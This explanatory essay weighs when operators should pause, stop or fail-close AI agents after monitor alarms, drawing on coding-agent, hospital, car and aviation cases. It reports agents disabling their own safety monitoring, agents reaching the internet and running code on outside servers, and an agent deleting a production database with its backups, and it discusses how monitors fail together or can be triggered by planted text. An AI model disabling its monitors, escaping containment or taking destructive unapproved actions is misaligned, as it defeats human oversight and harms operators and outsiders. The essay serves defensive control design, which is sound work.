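A stop order may not fully stop an AI system. The Homeland Security News Wire opinion article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a drill in which staff tell an agent to stop and then check that it can no longer use its tools or reach any system. Staff should run the drill with agents working together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do as a group.

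The person who decides whether to pause an AI system may not bear all the harm of waiting. Suppose a needless pause would cost a developer $100, while waiting during a real escape would cost the developer $1,000 and outsiders $99,000. If the developer counted only its own losses, it would pause when the probability of an escape was above 9%, although it should pause above 0.1% when everyone's losses are counted.

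Outsiders seem to bear much of the harm. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive whose company sells security services, refers to roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half involved an outside party. The US practices, however, are written mainly for developers and testers. The executive has an interest in stressing the danger to outsiders, but the threshold calculation doesn't depend on the exact share.

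### A coding agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight. A monitor flags a command to delete the old records, and nobody knows how often the monitor is wrong.

The shop can hold the command until an engineer reviews it. If no engineer is available before morning and the delay costs $500, while a wrongful deletion would do $50,000 of harm, holding the command is worthwhile if the monitor is right at least about 1% of the time. If an engineer on call can answer in ten minutes and the delay costs only $5, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. If the shop could restore the records for $1,000 from a good backup that the agent cannot reach, an overnight hold would be worthwhile only if the monitor was right at least a third of the time.

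IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent working for PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. A rule that held every deletion command would probably have prevented the loss, without needing a monitor to judge whether the agent was misbehaving.

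Pausing the whole session could itself do damage. If the agent stops halfway through moving the records, some customers may appear in both databases and others in neither. Engineers can avoid this by grouping changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or, if interrupted, leave the database as it was.

Pausing the agent's session will not stop other programs it has started, so the shop may have to revoke the agent's credentials. This is a small step if the agent has its own credentials, but it will take down the shop's website if the website logs in with the same ones. Giving every agent separate, short-lived credentials, as TechRadar recommends, would therefore make an early response less disruptive.

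The developer, unlike the shop, can find out whether the model's other customers are seeing the same thing. Several similar alarms from unrelated companies would be a good reason to investigate the model itself. Without such alarms, one alarm from one shop cannot justify stopping every customer's agents.

### A hospital warning system

The balance is different when people depend on the system for their safety. Suppose an AI system watches 500 hospital patients and warns nurses about those who are getting worse. One night, a monitor reports that the system's risk scores look wrong.

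In this made-up hospital, ten patients get worse each night. A working system would identify eight of them early. A faulty one would identify only two, because its low scores would falsely reassure staff. If the hospital switched the system off, nurses would find five on their ordinary rounds.

| Response | Early detections if the system is healthy | Early detections if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
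| Leave it on | 8 | 2 |
| Switch it off | 5 | 5 |
| Keep its warnings and restore ordinary rounds | At least 8 | At least 5 |

Switching off a healthy system loses three early detections, as does leaving a faulty one on. The hospital should therefore switch the system off at once only if the alarm is more likely to be true than false. Few monitors would meet that standard for a rare fault.

Keeping the warnings and restoring ordinary rounds works at least as well whichever explanation is true. For this to work, the hospital should hide the system's low-risk scores so that nurses do not skip patients because of them. The drawback is that rounds take up nurses' time. At five minutes a patient, one round of 500 patients takes about 42 hours of work, and other patients may wait longer for care. A hospital that had cut its night staff after installing the system might not be able to restore the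 rounds.

A system that controls treatment directly needs a different default. If it adjusts a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up, stopping the drug could be fatal within minutes. A safer response might be to keep the drug at the last dose a doctor approved and call a nurse. The EU's phrase "in a safe state" is useful because it requires somebody to work out in advance what the system should do when it stops.

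The developer faces a harder choice if the same model serves 200 hospitals, because withdrawing it would force all of them back to ordinary rounds on the same night, and neighbouring hospitals could not lend each other staff. The developer could instead warn every hospital at once and let each one restore its rounds before losing the system.

### Stopping a car

Engineers of automated cars have faced the same problem, since a car with an unexplained fault cannot simply switch itself off. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, calls for a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request, then starts to slow down and switches on its hazard lights. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

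The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 108 kilometres an hour, it then needs at least 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop. This gives drivers behind some warning, but the car may still stop in a motorway lane. Moving to the hard shoulder would be better, but that requires working sensors, which may be what has failed. The best manoeuvre depends on what still works, so choosing one requires a little diagnosis.

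A wrong diagnosis can make a safety manoeuvre dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the road, but this car should have stayed where it was until somebody had looked underneath. Cruise recalled its cars and changed the software.

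False alarms in automatic emergency braking can harm other people. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months. Complaints don't establish the false-alarm rate because nobody knows how many drivers experienced the problem without reporting it.

Suppose a car brakes needlessly at 8 metres per second squared for one second, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The gap between the cars shrinks by 12 metres, so a driver who was 10 metres behind will hit the car in front, but one who was 30 metres behind will not. Emergency braking can still be worthwhile if it prevents many more crashes than it causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, found that cars with both emergency braking and a collision warning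 had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without them.

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires tests for false alarms as well as misses. The car drives over a steel plate in one false-alarm test and between two parked cars in the other, and it fails if the system adds more than a small amount of braking. Two tests cannot establish how often a car will brake needlessly on real roads, but AI developers could take a similar approach. They could run a monitor on harmless sessions that look suspicious, such as a security team's authorised tests, and count how many it would have stopped.

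### Where the comparison with aviation and industry fails

An aircraft's collision avoidance system estimates how many seconds remain before a possible collision, so its designers know whether there is time to check an alarm before responding. AI monitors usually give no such estimate. In July, OpenAI's agents took about three days after reaching the internet to run code on Hugging Face's servers, but another agent might delete a database within seconds of an alarm. Operators therefore cannot assume they have time to investigate while an agent keeps running.

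Operators of AI systems can often act on an alarm first and still check it carefully. Unlike a pilot, who cannot stop in mid-air to think, an operator can pause an irreversible command. This removes the deadline, at least for that command, so the decision can wait until somebody has checked.

AI monitors built on similar models can fail together, as pressure sensors of the same kind can. According to Clubic, the US agencies advise using several monitor models, ideally from different families, so that they can check one another.

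Monitors built on models from different families may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study tested models on questions rather than as monitors, so its figures may not carry over to monitoring. But the results are a reason for developers to include checks that do not use a language model, such as network limits and machine logs.

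Aircraft rarely receive collision advisories in large numbers at once, whereas thousands of copies of an AI system may react to the same event together. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) described such a case after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and their requests created a backlog, so some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Asking for confirmation was cautious for each car but worked badly when many cars did it at once.

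Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and an update makes the monitor flag all of them. Reviewing the alarms at 20 minutes each would take people more than 3,300 hours. But the developer could not dismiss them as a fault, because many agents might be acting together, as they did in July. The developer could quickly test the monitor on recordings of sessions already known to be harmless. If it flags those too, the update probably caused the alarms. The developer could pause any irreversible actions during the test.

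The greatest difference between AI monitoring and industrial monitoring is that an AI system may interfere with its own monitor. A leaking pipe can affect its gauge only by physically damaging it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

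This makes an outage more informative than it would be in a chemical plant. If monitors fail by accident ten times a year and an agent disables one once a year, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the agent caused a given outage. That is easily enough to justify pausing the sessions the monitor was watching. It also strengthens the case for records the agent cannot change. TechRadar recommends relying on logs kept by the system the agent acts on, and treating the agent's account of its own behaviour as a claim rather than evidence.

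Some aviation practices also apply to AI monitoring. Crews practise their responses, and the FAA does not punish a trained pilot merely for following an advisory. An engineer who stops an expensive training run after a false alarm needs similar protection, because otherwise other engineers will hesitate to act on later alarms.

### Objections to automatic stopping

One objection to automatic stops is that attackers could trigger them on purpose. They could plant text that sets off a company's monitor and halts its agents, or attack the monitor itself if the system is fail-closed, meaning that the agents stop when the monitor fails. A protective system can also halt work by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and some hospitals had to postpone operations.

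A false alarm does much less harm if it can automatically stop only one session. Operators can require independent evidence, such as a network log, before stopping hundreds. Failing closed is also easier to defend for a training run than for a hospital, where people need a fallback that works without the AI. Control Room, OpenAI's fail-closed system, covers research jobs, which can usually wait.

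Another worry is that an automatic stop removes the person who might notice, as Petrov did, that an alarm is absurd. The main reply is that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, a warning MeriTalk attributes to participants in NIST's workshop. A person can also still exercise judgement after a pause, with more time than before. This reply applies only to steps that are easy to reverse. A person should decide whether to withdraw a system that patients rely on, unless leaving it running is clearly more dangerous.

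Operators also need to stop the automation from repeating a mistake. The 737 MAX's software pushed the nose down again after pilots had corrected its position. If a reviewer has examined a session and allowed it to continue, the monitor should pause it again only if there is new evidence.

If nearly every pause is needless, reviewers may learn to click "continue" without reading, and the stop will then delay a dangerous agent by only a few seconds. In the plant experiments, busy people whose alarms were mostly false went back to ignoring them. An operator can measure this by occasionally inserting recordings of known misconduct among the alarms and counting how many the reviewers let through. If the count is high, the operator should reduce the number of alarms or hire more reviewers.

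Security teams also sometimes watch a human intruder before shutting them out, because acting too early may leave hidden ways back in. They have a better option with an AI agent, because they can often save its state, stop it and study a copy in an isolated environment. They may still lose information about outside systems that the copy cannot reach. Leaving the original running to watch it would be reasonable only if a barrier it has not already breached keeps it away from everyone else.
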